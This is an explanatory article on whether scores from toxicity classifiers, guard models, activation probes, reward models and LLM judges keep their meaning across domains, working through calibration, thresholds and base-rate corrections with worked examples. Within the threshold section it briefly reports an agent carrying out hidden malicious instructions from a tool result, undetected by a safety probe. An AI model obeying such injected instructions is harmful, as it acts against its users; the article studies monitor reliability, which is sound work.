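# Do reward and harm classifier scores stay calibrated across domains?

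## What would it mean for a score to keep its meaning?

Online platforms and AI companies use scorers, models that take in a text and return one number for how harmful or how good it is. They then apply a rule to that number to decide, for example, whether to hide a comment, block a chatbot's reply, or leave a web page out of the training data. Developers fit a scorer on one body of text, the source domain, and they or others then run it on a different one, the target domain. Whether the numbers mean the same in both domains is a question about calibration, the match between scores and observed frequencies, and about dataset shift, the differences between a model's training data and the data it handles in use.

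Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that will probably drive someone out of the discussion. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) notes that Jigsaw trained the model on comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. Suppose a developer sends it a chatbot's reply and gets a score of 0.7, and the pipeline has to publish the reply or block it.

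A score of 0.7 is usually read to mean that 7 out of 10 people would find the text toxic, as *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains. *Digital Guardians* (2025) reports a recommended threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 for research use, so this reply is at the bottom of that range. Neither the usual reading nor the recommended threshold establishes what 0.7 means for text that a chatbot wrote.

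Researchers have faced this choice many times. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter their training data. It also reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic, a mix unlike that of real comment sections or chatbot output. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, so remaining users have to find another scorer and work out what the new scores mean.

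### What developers fit each scorer to

Perspective is a toxicity classifier, a model trained on comments that annotators marked as toxic or not. Its score estimates how readers would mark a new comment.

A guard model is a language model that developers fine-tune on a large labelled corpus and run as a separate check on a chatbot's inputs and outputs. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audits the guard models Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which both classify text using a fixed list of forbidden content.

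An activation probe is a small formula, often just a weighted sum, computed from the chatbot's own internal activations, so it doesn't need a second model. Developers fit it to labelled examples. Sadhu and colleagues needed only about ten pairs of compliant and violating texts to build one for a single domain.

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or another AI picks the better answer in each pair, and the model is trained to give that answer the higher score. Scores have no fixed upper or lower limit.

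An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade, and it doesn't have to be fitted to labels for the task. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked thirteen such judges to give the probability that an answer was correct, as a number between 0 and 1.

### Three things "absolute meaning" can be

The most natural candidate for a score's meaning is a probability, so that 70% of texts that score 0.7 are harmful. A researcher measuring how much of a platform is toxic needs scores to work this way, because they then add up to the expected number of toxic comments.

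A team with a fixed number of human reviewers may care more about a fixed error rate, where, say, 1% of harmless texts score above some threshold *t*, wherever those texts come from. The value of *t* is arbitrary here and could be 0.7 or −12.

For a reward model, keeping its meaning could mean that a score measures quality on a common scale, so that a reward of 2 marks an equally good answer whether the prompt asks for a poem or for tax advice. A developer who keeps every answer with a reward above 2 as training data relies on such a scale.

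A harm score can remain an accurate probability across domains while its false positive rate at a fixed threshold changes. Suppose half the texts in one domain score 0.1 and half score 0.9, while in another domain half score 0.4 and half score 0.6, and all these scores are exact probabilities of harm. At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags 10% of the harmless texts in the first domain and 40% in the second. The false positive rate can also stay the same while the probability changes. If harmless texts become more common but both kinds of text look as they did before, the system flags the same share of harmless texts, but a flagged text is less likely to be harmful. Similarly, a reward model could rank the answers to every prompt correctly and still give three extra points to all answers about cooking, so equal scores would not mean equal quality across topics.

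Reading a score as a probability also requires knowing what counts as the label. "7 out of 10 people would find this toxic" is a probability if the label is the verdict of one randomly chosen reader, but many datasets use a majority vote instead. If 70% of readers find a comment toxic, a majority of five random readers will call it toxic 84% of the time. A score of 0.70 would then be calibrated for the first label but not the second, so a claim of calibration needs to specify the label.

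### Ten texts by hand

The standard metrics are easiest to understand on a small invented sample of five harmful and five harmless texts. The last column gives a second set of scores, each equal to 0.5 plus half the original score.

| Text | Label | Score | Squared error | Squeezed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.975 |
| B | harmful | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.950 |
| C | harmful | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.900 |
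| D | harmless | 0.70 | 0.4900 | 0.850 |
| E | harmful | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.825 |
| F | harmless | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.700 |
| G | harmful | 0.30 | 0.4900 | 0.650 |
| H | harmless | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.575 |
| I | harmless | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.550 |
| J | harmless | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.525 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that score above the threshold, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful texts that do. With the original scores and a threshold of 0.5, one of the five harmless texts (D) scores above the threshold, so the FPR is 20%. Four of the five harmful texts (A, B, C and E) also score above it, so the TPR is 80%.

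A scorer is calibrated on a set of texts if, for every score *s*, a share *s* of the texts with that score carries the label. The calibration curve plots the actual share at each score, so a calibrated scorer's curve is the diagonal. Ten texts are too few to draw a curve, so analysts group the scores into bins. The five highest-scoring texts average 0.80, and 4 of them are harmful. The five lowest-scoring texts average 0.20, and 1 of them is harmful. In both bins, the share of harmful texts equals the average score.

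The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the mean score and the actual share in each bin, weighted by the number of texts in the bin. Here it is 0, but with five equal bins it would be 0.21 if a score on a boundary goes into the upper bin and 0.09 if it goes into the lower one. Real samples are larger, but Afrin and Shihab still treat ECE as a secondary measure because it depends on how the analyst chooses the bins.

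Their primary measures include the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and a label of 0 or 1. Unlike ECE, it doesn't use bins. The squared errors in the table add up to 1.35, so the Brier score is 0.135, and lower is better. The Brier score also penalizes a scorer that can't separate harmful texts from harmless ones, which ECE can fail to do. A scorer that returned 0.5 for every text would have an ECE of 0 on this sample, because half the texts are harmful, but its Brier score would be 0.25.

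AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful text outscores a random harmless one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it with half credit for ties:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a harmful text and S⁻ that of a harmless one. The table holds 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. A, B and C each beat all five harmless texts, E beats four and G beats three. That is 22 wins out of 25, an AUROC of 0.88. The lazy scorer ties on every pair and gets 0.5.

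### Setting a threshold from a budget of false alarms

Deployed systems often start from the FPR they can afford and work backwards. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as

τ = Q₁₋α({ s(x) : x in C })

Here α is the FPR budget, C is a set of harmless texts, and Q₁₋α is the quantile that leaves a share α of their scores above it. In the table the harmless scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.70. A budget of 20% allows one false alarm among these five texts, so the threshold is 0.40 and only D exceeds it.

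*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) did the same with 10,000 opening messages from WildChat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, at budgets from 0.1% to 10%. With a 1% budget, the rule sets the threshold at the 101st highest score, so 100 messages exceed it.

A small set C can give a bad threshold by chance, and Gao calculates how large C must be. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless texts. The true FPR will exceed 5% only if all *m* texts score below the top 5% of harmless scores, which has a probability of 0.95 to the power *m*. That probability drops below 5% at *m* = 59, so the operator needs at least 59 harmless texts to be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 5%. By the same formula, a 1% limit requires 299. The guarantee also assumes that the harmless texts in deployment come from the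 same distribution as C, and adding more texts from the wrong distribution doesn't make that assumption true.

The rule doesn't use harmful texts, so it doesn't guarantee any particular TPR. Gao tested a probe on an AI agent that had just read a tool result containing hidden malicious instructions. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to carry out the instructions.

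### Good ranking is no evidence that the numbers hold

The squeezed scores in the table's last column are what a scorer might return on an unfamiliar domain where every text looks somewhat suspicious. The order of the ten texts hasn't changed. E still scores above four harmless texts and G above three, so the AUROC is still 0.88.

Afrin and Shihab prove that this always happens. If *g* is strictly increasing, then *g*(a) > *g*(b) exactly when a > b, and ties stay ties. Every comparison between a harmful and a harmless text therefore comes out as before. AUROC is the average of those comparisons, so it cannot change.

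Everything else in the example did change. All ten texts now score above 0.5, so the old threshold flags every one of them and the FPR goes from 20% to 100%. The Brier score rises from 0.135 to 0.229. The average score is 0.75 although only half the texts are harmful, and Afrin and Shihab show that the average calibration error can never be smaller than that difference, here 0.25. A developer who labelled these ten texts and checked only the AUROC would see no problem at all. (A new threshold of 0.75 would restore the old decisions exactly, which is why a preserved ranking is still worth having.)

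Measurements on real scorers also show that ranking can hold up across domains while calibration gets worse. Sadhu and colleagues fitted their probe in each of 20 regulatory domains, such as data protection and healthcare, and tested it in all the others. AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, but ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.156. Thresholds set for a 5% FPR in one domain gave a median FPR of 7% in the others, and at least 26% in the worst 5% of domain pairs. All 20 domains come from one benchmark with one text format, so moving from newspaper comments to chatbot replies could easily cause larger errors.

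Older work found larger gaps. In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) studied eleven scorers that measure whether generated text is faithful to its source. On one set of summaries, a scorer with an AUROC of 0.77 was right only 21% of the time when its cut-off was set using other datasets, which is worse than the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) tested Perspective in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, using 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election and sampled evenly across the range of scores. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet, and the majority decided. The AUROC was 0.90, but a score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of toxicity of only about 0.2. The even sampling affects the AUROC but cannot explain the 0.2, because a calibration curve estimates the probability of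 toxicity separately at each score. The choice of annotators could explain some of the gap. The strictest marked 103 tweets as toxic and the most lenient marked 12, so a different panel would have produced a different curve, although all five individual curves lay well below Perspective's scores. Jigsaw has since retrained the model, so the 0.2 describes only those tweets and the model of that time, consistent with Afrin and Shihab's description of calibration as "local to a distribution".

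Statisticians classify differences between two domains by what stays fixed. In label shift, the base rate (the share of texts that are actually harmful) changes, but harmful texts look the same as before, and so do harmless ones. In covariate shift, the mix of texts changes, but each text would keep its label. In concept shift, the same text would get a different label because the rule or the annotators changed. The chatbot reply that scored 0.7 probably involves all three. Chatbots are seldom rude, they write in paragraphs that few newspaper commenters would produce, and "likely to make someone leave a discussion" is an odd test for a conversation with a machine.

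## What happens to a score when harmful text becomes rarer or more common?

Label shift is the simplest of these differences to correct. Suppose a developer calibrates a scorer on a sample in which half the texts are harmful, much as Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores, then runs it on a platform where only 5% are. Assume that harmful and harmless texts each look the same in both places.

Because the scorer is calibrated on the sample, 700 of every 1,000 sample texts that score 0.7 are harmful and 300 are harmless. On the platform, harmful texts are a tenth as common (5% instead of 50%) and harmless texts are 1.9 times as common (95% instead of 50%). An equally large sample from the platform would therefore have 70 harmful and 570 harmless texts at this score, so a platform text that scores 0.7 has a 70/640, or about 11%, probability of being harmful.

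Bayes' rule gives the general formula. It is simplest in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If π is the base rate in the source domain, then

odds of harm at score *s* = [P(*s* | harmful) ÷ P(*s* | harmless)] × [π ÷ (1 − π)]

The first bracket compares how often harmful and harmless texts receive this score. Label shift leaves it unchanged. The second bracket is the prior odds, the odds of harm before anyone looks at the score. If the base rate in the target domain is π′, then

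new odds = old odds × [π′ ÷ (1 − π′)] ÷ [π ÷ (1 − π)]

For a score of 0.7, the old odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. The prior odds fall from 1 to 1/19, and multiplying 2.33 by 1/19 gives new odds of 0.123, or again a probability of 11%. At a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1/99 and the probability is about 2%.

The formula can also be used to find the score that corresponds to a given probability of harm. A text on the 5% platform has a 70% probability of being harmful if its old odds were 2.33 × 19 = 44.3, which is a score of 0.98.

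| Score, calibrated on a half-harmful sample | Probability at a 20% base rate | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 37% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 69% | 32% | 8% |
| 0.98 | 92% | 72% | 33% |

When harm is rare, most of the useful range is at the very top of the scale, where small calibration errors become large ones. If texts that score 0.98 are harmful only 95% of the time in the source sample, few people would notice the three-point error. At a 5% base rate, however, the formula gives those texts a 72% probability of being harmful, when the true probability is 50%.

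Harmful text can also become more common. A developer might calibrate a scorer on ordinary traffic, 5% of it harmful, and then use it on prompts from a red-teaming exercise, where testers try to provoke bad behavior and half the prompts are harmful. A score of 0.1 looks safe on ordinary traffic, but among the testers' prompts it means a 68% chance of harm.

### What a change in the base rate leaves alone

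Changing the mix of harmful and harmless texts doesn't affect the false-positive rate, which is computed only from harmless texts, or the true-positive rate, which is computed only from harmful ones. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove this for any fixed classifier in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The classifier's output depends on the label only through the text, so if the distribution of texts within each class stays the same, the distribution of outputs within each class does too. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix either.

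A threshold chosen to keep the FPR below a limit therefore still does so after label shift. At a threshold of 0.5, the scorer in the ten-text example had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, and it would have the same rates on a platform where 5% of texts are harmful.

Precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, would fall from 80% to 17% if 5% of texts were harmful. Out of 1,000 texts, the system would flag 40 of the 50 harmful ones and 190 of the 950 harmless ones. If 1% of texts were harmful, precision would be 4%. An operator who chose the threshold because four in five flags were correct would need to choose a new one.

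The average score can also misstate how common harmful text is. In the same example, harmful texts have a mean score of 0.72 and harmless texts have a mean of 0.28. If 5% of the texts are harmful, the mean over all texts is 0.30, so a researcher who used that mean to estimate the share of harmful texts would report six times the true rate.

A change in how common harmful text is can change which of two scorers seems better. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges at Meta on 1,000 labelled examples, 83 of which violated a safety policy. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B was more accurate, at 90% against 85%. With the same error rates on a set where half the examples were violations, A would be more accurate, at 81% against 75%.

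Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR and doesn't depend on the base rate. Judge A has a J of 0.61 and judge B has 0.49. They argue that J shows how well a judge preserves differences between chatbots. If one chatbot breaks the rules 10 percentage points more often than another, judge A will report a gap of 6.1 points on average. J is therefore a good guide for comparing chatbots, but a team that has to review every flag might prefer B, because A's 16 extra catches come with 64 extra false alarms.

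### Finding the new base rate by counting flags

The odds correction needs the target's base rate, and usually nobody has labelled the target. The share of texts that a scorer flags is a poor substitute, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases:

flagged share = TPR × π′ + FPR × (1 − π′)

The developer can measure TPR and FPR on labelled source texts and count the flags in the target. That leaves one unknown:

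π′ = (flagged share − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. Machine-learning researchers call it adjusted classify and count, or the adjusted count (Moreo, 2025, *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*). It requires label shift because TPR and FPR must be the same in both domains. The two rates must also differ from each other, or the formula divides by zero.

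Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, now recommend it for LLM judges. The judge in their running example has a TPR of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, where specificity is the share of negatives that the judge correctly leaves alone, or 1 − FPR. In their paper a positive is a correct answer, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge that flags harmful replies. If the judge flags 42% of a chatbot's replies, the estimate is

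(0.42 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.20

So 20% of the replies are harmful, less than half the rate implied by the raw count. This judge's false alarms and misses cancel out when the true rate is 75%. Its estimates are too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above.

Even a much better judge can give a badly wrong rate when positives are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a TPR of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Correcting for these error rates changed almost nothing where it matched about 20% of pairs, but mattered most where it matched only 5 to 8%. By the formula, a raw rate of 6% becomes 3.3%.

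The adjusted count is also noisy, because dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. Suppose the developer measured the judge's error rates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies and then ran it on a practically unlimited number of target replies. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 percentage points on either side of the 20%. Under their rule for dividing the labels better, the developer would label 2.4 times as many harmless as harmful replies, which would narrow the interval to about 10 points on either side.

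If the developer instead labelled 200 random replies from the target and counted the harmful ones, the interval would be only 5.5 points on each side. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, and likewise found none accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat a plain count of the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction therefore makes most sense when the labels already exist, or when one set of labels can serve many target domains.

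Other estimators can give more precise estimates from the same labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that the adjusted count was much noisier than a method that calibrates the judge's continuous scores, at a J of about 0.44. But the adjusted count held up better when the labelled set had a different class balance from the target. Lee and colleagues explain that many of the alternatives assume that a flagged text is as likely to be harmful in the target as in the labelled set, or that the judge's average error is the same in both, and these quantities change with the base rate. In their simulation, the true rate was 50% in the target and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Of the five estimators they compared, only the adjusted count remained unbiased.

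### Several kinds of harm at once

Many guard models sort texts into categories such as violence, fraud and self-harm, each with its own base rate. Lipton and colleagues extend the adjusted count to multiple categories with black box shift estimation (BBSE). It uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often each predicted category occurs with each true one.

The developer records the share of labelled source texts in each cell of this table, then runs the classifier on unlabelled target texts and records the share of predictions in each category. The developer then solves a set of linear equations for the weights *w*. Each weight is a true category's share of the target texts divided by its share of the source texts.

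With two categories this gives the same answer as before. If half the source replies are harmful, the judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 flags 45% of them correctly and 15% wrongly, misses 5%, and correctly passes 35%. In the target it flags 42% and passes 58%, so the equations are

0.45 × *w*(harmful) + 0.15 × *w*(harmless) = 0.42

0.05 × *w*(harmful) + 0.35 × *w*(harmless) = 0.58

The solution is a weight of 0.4 for harmful replies and 1.6 for harmless ones. Multiplying 0.4 by the old base rate of 50% gives the new base rate of 20%. Multiplying the old odds of harm at any score by the ratio of the weights, 0.4/1.6 = 0.25, gives the new odds, so a score of 0.7 that was calibrated in the source now corresponds to a 37% chance of harm.

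BBSE doesn't need calibrated scores, or even an accurate classifier. Besides label shift, Lipton and colleagues require that every category in the target also occurs in the source, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The matrix isn't invertible if, for example, the classifier treats fraud and self-harm texts exactly alike, because we then can't use its predictions to estimate how many there are of each.

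Even an invertible matrix can give bad estimates. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, points out that developers often estimate each column from at most a few hundred examples, and that inverting the matrix can turn small errors in it into large errors in the base rates. The problem is worst for rare categories. Kimura's method gives a range of plausible base rates instead of a single figure, and shares information between similar categories.

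### Using the scores themselves

Counting flags throws away the difference between a text that scores 0.51 and one that scores 0.99. In 2002 Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a method that uses the full scores. It relies on expectation-maximization (EM), a standard technique that alternates between two estimates until they agree. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, write out the steps:

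1. Start with the source's base rate as the guess for the target.
2. Correct the score of every target text for the guessed base rate, using the odds formula.
3. Average the corrected probabilities, and take that average as the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the same judge returns only two scores, 0.75 for replies it flags and 0.125 for the rest. Given its error rates, these scores are exactly calibrated on a source where half the replies are harmful. In the target, 42% of replies score 0.75 and 58% score 0.125, so the average score is 39%. Correcting the scores for a base rate of 39% lowers the average to 32%, and repeating the correction with each new average gives 28%, then 26%. The average settles at 20%, which matches the adjusted count, and the procedure also gives a corrected probability for each reply.

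Unlike the other two methods, EM needs calibrated scores. If the judge had returned 0.90 and 0.05 for the same two groups of replies, its flags, TPR, FPR, AUROC and adjusted count would be the same, but EM would settle at 37%. Zhang and colleagues note that calibrating only the probability of the most likely category isn't enough, because EM needs correct probabilities for every category.

In the earlier comparisons that Zhang and colleagues review, EM usually beat the confusion-matrix methods when the classifier was well calibrated. Their method, LEIP, needs a weaker form of calibration. It starts with the texts the classifier is most confident about, counts their predicted categories, then works through the less confident ones, updating the base rates after each. It consistently beat EM on two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, across several calibration methods and strengths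 of label shift. Neither collection contains text, and LEIP relies on a classifier that is confident and nearly always right on most inputs, which is often not true of harm classifiers on unfamiliar text.

Moreo tested EM on text, where it did poorly when the domain itself changed, for example from film reviews to business reviews. Moreo also proves that estimating base rates and calibrating scores are, in a sense, the same problem. If a method could find the exact share of harmful texts in any unlabelled set, applying it separately to all texts that score 0.7, then to all that score 0.8, and so on, would give the whole calibration curve. A method that uses no target labels therefore has to rely on an assumption instead.

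### When the error rates change too

For all three methods, the assumption is label shift, and the adjusted count shows what happens when it fails. Suppose the true rate of harmful replies in the target is still 20%, but the new chatbot writes in a style that the judge finds slightly suspicious, so its specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The judge now flags 0.9 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 50% of replies. The developer, who still believes the old error rates, calculates

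(0.50 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.33

The estimated base rate is 33% instead of 20%. BBSE gives the same figure, and so does EM with the two calibrated scores. A flagged share of 50% fits both a 33% base rate with the old specificity and a 20% base rate with the new specificity, so we can't determine which is correct from the flagged share alone.

The problem is worse when harmful text is rare, because nearly all texts are then harmless and even a small increase in the FPR adds many false flags. For example, a classifier might have a TPR of 90% and a measured FPR of 3%. On a platform where 1% of texts are harmful and the FPR is really 4%, the adjusted count would be 2.1%, more than double the true rate.

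Measurements on LLM judges suggest that such changes are common. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the items that language models recommended were in a catalog. Compared with human labels, the judge was wrong in 2.3% of cases for MovieLens, 7.5% for Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon. The paper therefore corrected the results for each catalog using the judge's error rates on that catalog. For MovieLens, however, it had only three labelled items from outside the catalog, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

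*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing error rates between two chatbots can make the less accurate one look better. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Adjusting the count with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind, so the correction increased the error and the interval excluded the true difference. Measuring the error rates separately for each model widened the interval to between 64 points behind and 53 points ahead, which is too wide to show which model was better.

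Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values. This check would have detected the problem in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points and the difference in J was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The check also needs human labels for both models, which removes much of the saving from sharing a correction.

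Some departures from label shift can be detected without target labels. If the flagged share in a large target sample is below the FPR measured in the source, the adjusted count of harmful texts is negative, which can't happen under label shift unless the measured rates are wrong. A stricter check uses the full distribution of scores. Under label shift, the target's histogram must be a mixture of the source's histograms for harmful and harmless texts, so if no mixture fits, something other than the share of harmful texts has changed. A good fit doesn't rule out such a change, because harmless texts written in a more suspicious style can produce the same histogram as a larger number of harmful ones.

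A wrong correction can also worsen decisions about individual cases. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) applied BBSE to medical image classifiers used on images from a different scanner, in 18 scenarios with different class frequencies. BBSE lowered macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, in all 18. The scanner had changed how the images of each class looked, so the estimated base rates were unreliable, and the correction pushed predictions toward the class estimated to be most common.

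### Hate speech under a simulated shift

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested these corrections on HateXplain, a dataset of posts that human annotators sorted into hate speech, offensive speech and neither. They mainly studied Jev, a commercial model from September 2026 that returns a probability for each option in a user-supplied list. Its vendor describes it as calibrated. They measured ECE on the option with the highest probability, comparing that probability with how often the option was correct.

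Jev was poorly calibrated on the original HateXplain test set, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.279. It gave 45.5% of the posts a confidence of at least 0.9 but was right on only 67.4% of those. Iqbal and colleagues then resampled the test set to 200 different mixes of the three categories. The ECE averaged 0.271 across these mixes, so changing how common each category was had little effect on the average error.

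EM without any labels lowered this figure to 0.254. Calibrating Jev on labelled posts from the original mix before running EM lowered it to 0.071. Most of the improvement came from fixing Jev's existing errors, and only a small part from correcting the base rates.

The label-free version also needed an unusual starting point, because EM normally starts from the base rates in the training data and Jev wasn't trained on this task. Iqbal and colleagues used the average of Jev's own predictions on a separate set of posts. For Jev and two similar models, the average predicted share of hate speech was 44% to 58%, when the true share was 30.9%. But starting from the true shares made calibration worse than no correction at all, probably because EM then treats the model's consistent over-prediction of hate speech as evidence that hate speech has become more common.

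Averages over many shifts also hide bad individual cases. Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted about 80% of Jev's predictions on the original mix of posts. On average, the error rate among accepted predictions barely changed under shift, but one simulated mix raised it by 22 points. They created every mix by resampling the same posts, so the posts within each category never changed. For this reason, they describe their results as an optimistic case for correcting base rates.

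## Why can a score drift even if people would label every text as before?

The base-rate corrections assume label shift, but a new domain usually brings new topics and styles too. This change in the mix of texts (covariate shift) can break a score's calibration even if people would judge each text as before, because scorers give the same number to very different kinds of text.

Suppose a toxicity classifier gives a score of 0.6 both to rude banter between friends and to serious insults. Readers consider 20% of this banter harmful and 80% of the insults. On the source platform, one third of the texts with this score are banter and two thirds are insults, so the share that is harmful is

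1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 80% = 60%

and the score is calibrated. On a gaming forum, 80% of the texts with this score are banter, so the share is only

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%

No reader has changed their mind about any text. With any number of kinds of text, the calibration curve at a score *s* is

P(harmful | *s*) = sum over kinds *k* of P(*k* | *s*) × P(harmful | *k*, *s*)

In the example, each kind of text is as harmful as before, but the mix of kinds scoring 0.6 has changed. Depending on the mix, anywhere from 20% to 80% of texts with that score can be harmful.

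The false-positive rate also changes, which would not happen under label shift. The table below adds 700 neutral texts to each domain, all of them harmless and scoring 0. The system flags every text that scores above 0.5.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral texts | 700 | 700 |
| Banter | 100 | 240 |
| Insults | 200 | 60 |
| Harmful texts | 180 | 96 |
| Flagged texts | 300 | 300 |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 23% |
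| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Both domains have 700 scores of 0 and 300 scores of 0.6, so nobody could detect the change from the scores alone. The adjusted count would put the share of harmful texts in the target at 18%, the same as in the source, but the true share is 9.6%.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports a real case in 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had labelled for toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain at least one of these words, compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. Haiku therefore raised more false alarms deeper in a thread. According to its flags, toxicity rose 0.93 percentage points with each level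 of replies, while according to the human labels it fell 0.12 points.

Among comments with the same number of these words, Haiku's false alarms no longer rose with depth. Yue and Vance also replaced "you" with "they" in a sample of the comments, which removed two thirds of the false rise, so the word itself causes most of that rise. The adjusted count, which corrects for Haiku's overall error rates, more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points per level, because it applied one pair of error rates to every depth.

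### What has to stay the same

Any method that estimates the share of harmful texts in an unlabelled domain has to carry something over from a labelled one, and Wu and Resnick distinguish two things it can carry over.

- **A stable calibration curve.** A text that scores 0.6 is as likely to be harmful in the target as in the source. The developer looks up every target score on the source's calibration curve and averages the results.
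- **Stable class-conditional densities.** Harmful texts have the same distribution of scores in both domains, and so do harmless texts. The developer looks for the mixture of these two distributions that best fits the target's scores.

Under label shift the densities stay stable, and the adjusted count and EM both rely on this. But the odds formula shows that if the base rate changes while the densities stay stable, the calibration curve must move unless the scorer is perfect. When the base rate changes, a developer with an imperfect scorer therefore has to choose between assuming stable densities and assuming a stable calibration curve.

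Wu and Resnick connect this choice to the direction of cause and effect between label and text. A customer's opinion of a product shapes the words of the review, so the label causes the text, which suggests stable densities. If more customers like the product, there will be more positive reviews, but a typical positive review will read as it did before. When the label is whether other shoppers find a review helpful, the text causes the label because shoppers read the review before judging it. This suggests a stable curve. If reviews become longer, shoppers will still judge a review of any given length as they did before.

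### Does the writer or the reader make a text toxic?

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* that whether the text causes the label or the reverse depends on how researchers collected the labels. The label causes the text if writers state their intent before they write, but the text causes the label if other people read the text and annotate its intent.

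By this test, most toxicity labels come from the text. Perspective defines toxicity by a comment's effect on its readers, and annotators label each comment after reading it. Wu and Resnick also think the same is true in many social media settings.

Labels in chatbot safety datasets can be assigned before the text is written or after it, and one set of prompts can have both kinds of label. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite each of 5,692 prompts at eleven levels of harm, so the assigned level caused the text. It then selected 150 of the results and had 100 people rate how harmful each one was, so the text caused the rating. The assigned levels and the human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean they put the prompts in the same order.

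The calibration curve may be unstable even if the text causes the label. Wu and Resnick point out that two different texts can get the same score, and one can be more common in the source domain while the other is more common in the target. This happened with the banter and the insults, where readers supplied all the labels and judged every text as before.

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) proves that the curve stays the same under every possible change in the mix of source texts if and only if all texts with the same score have the same chance of being harmful. A classifier that gave banter 0.2 and insults 0.8 would meet this condition. Multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within many groups of texts, is meant to bring a classifier closer to it.

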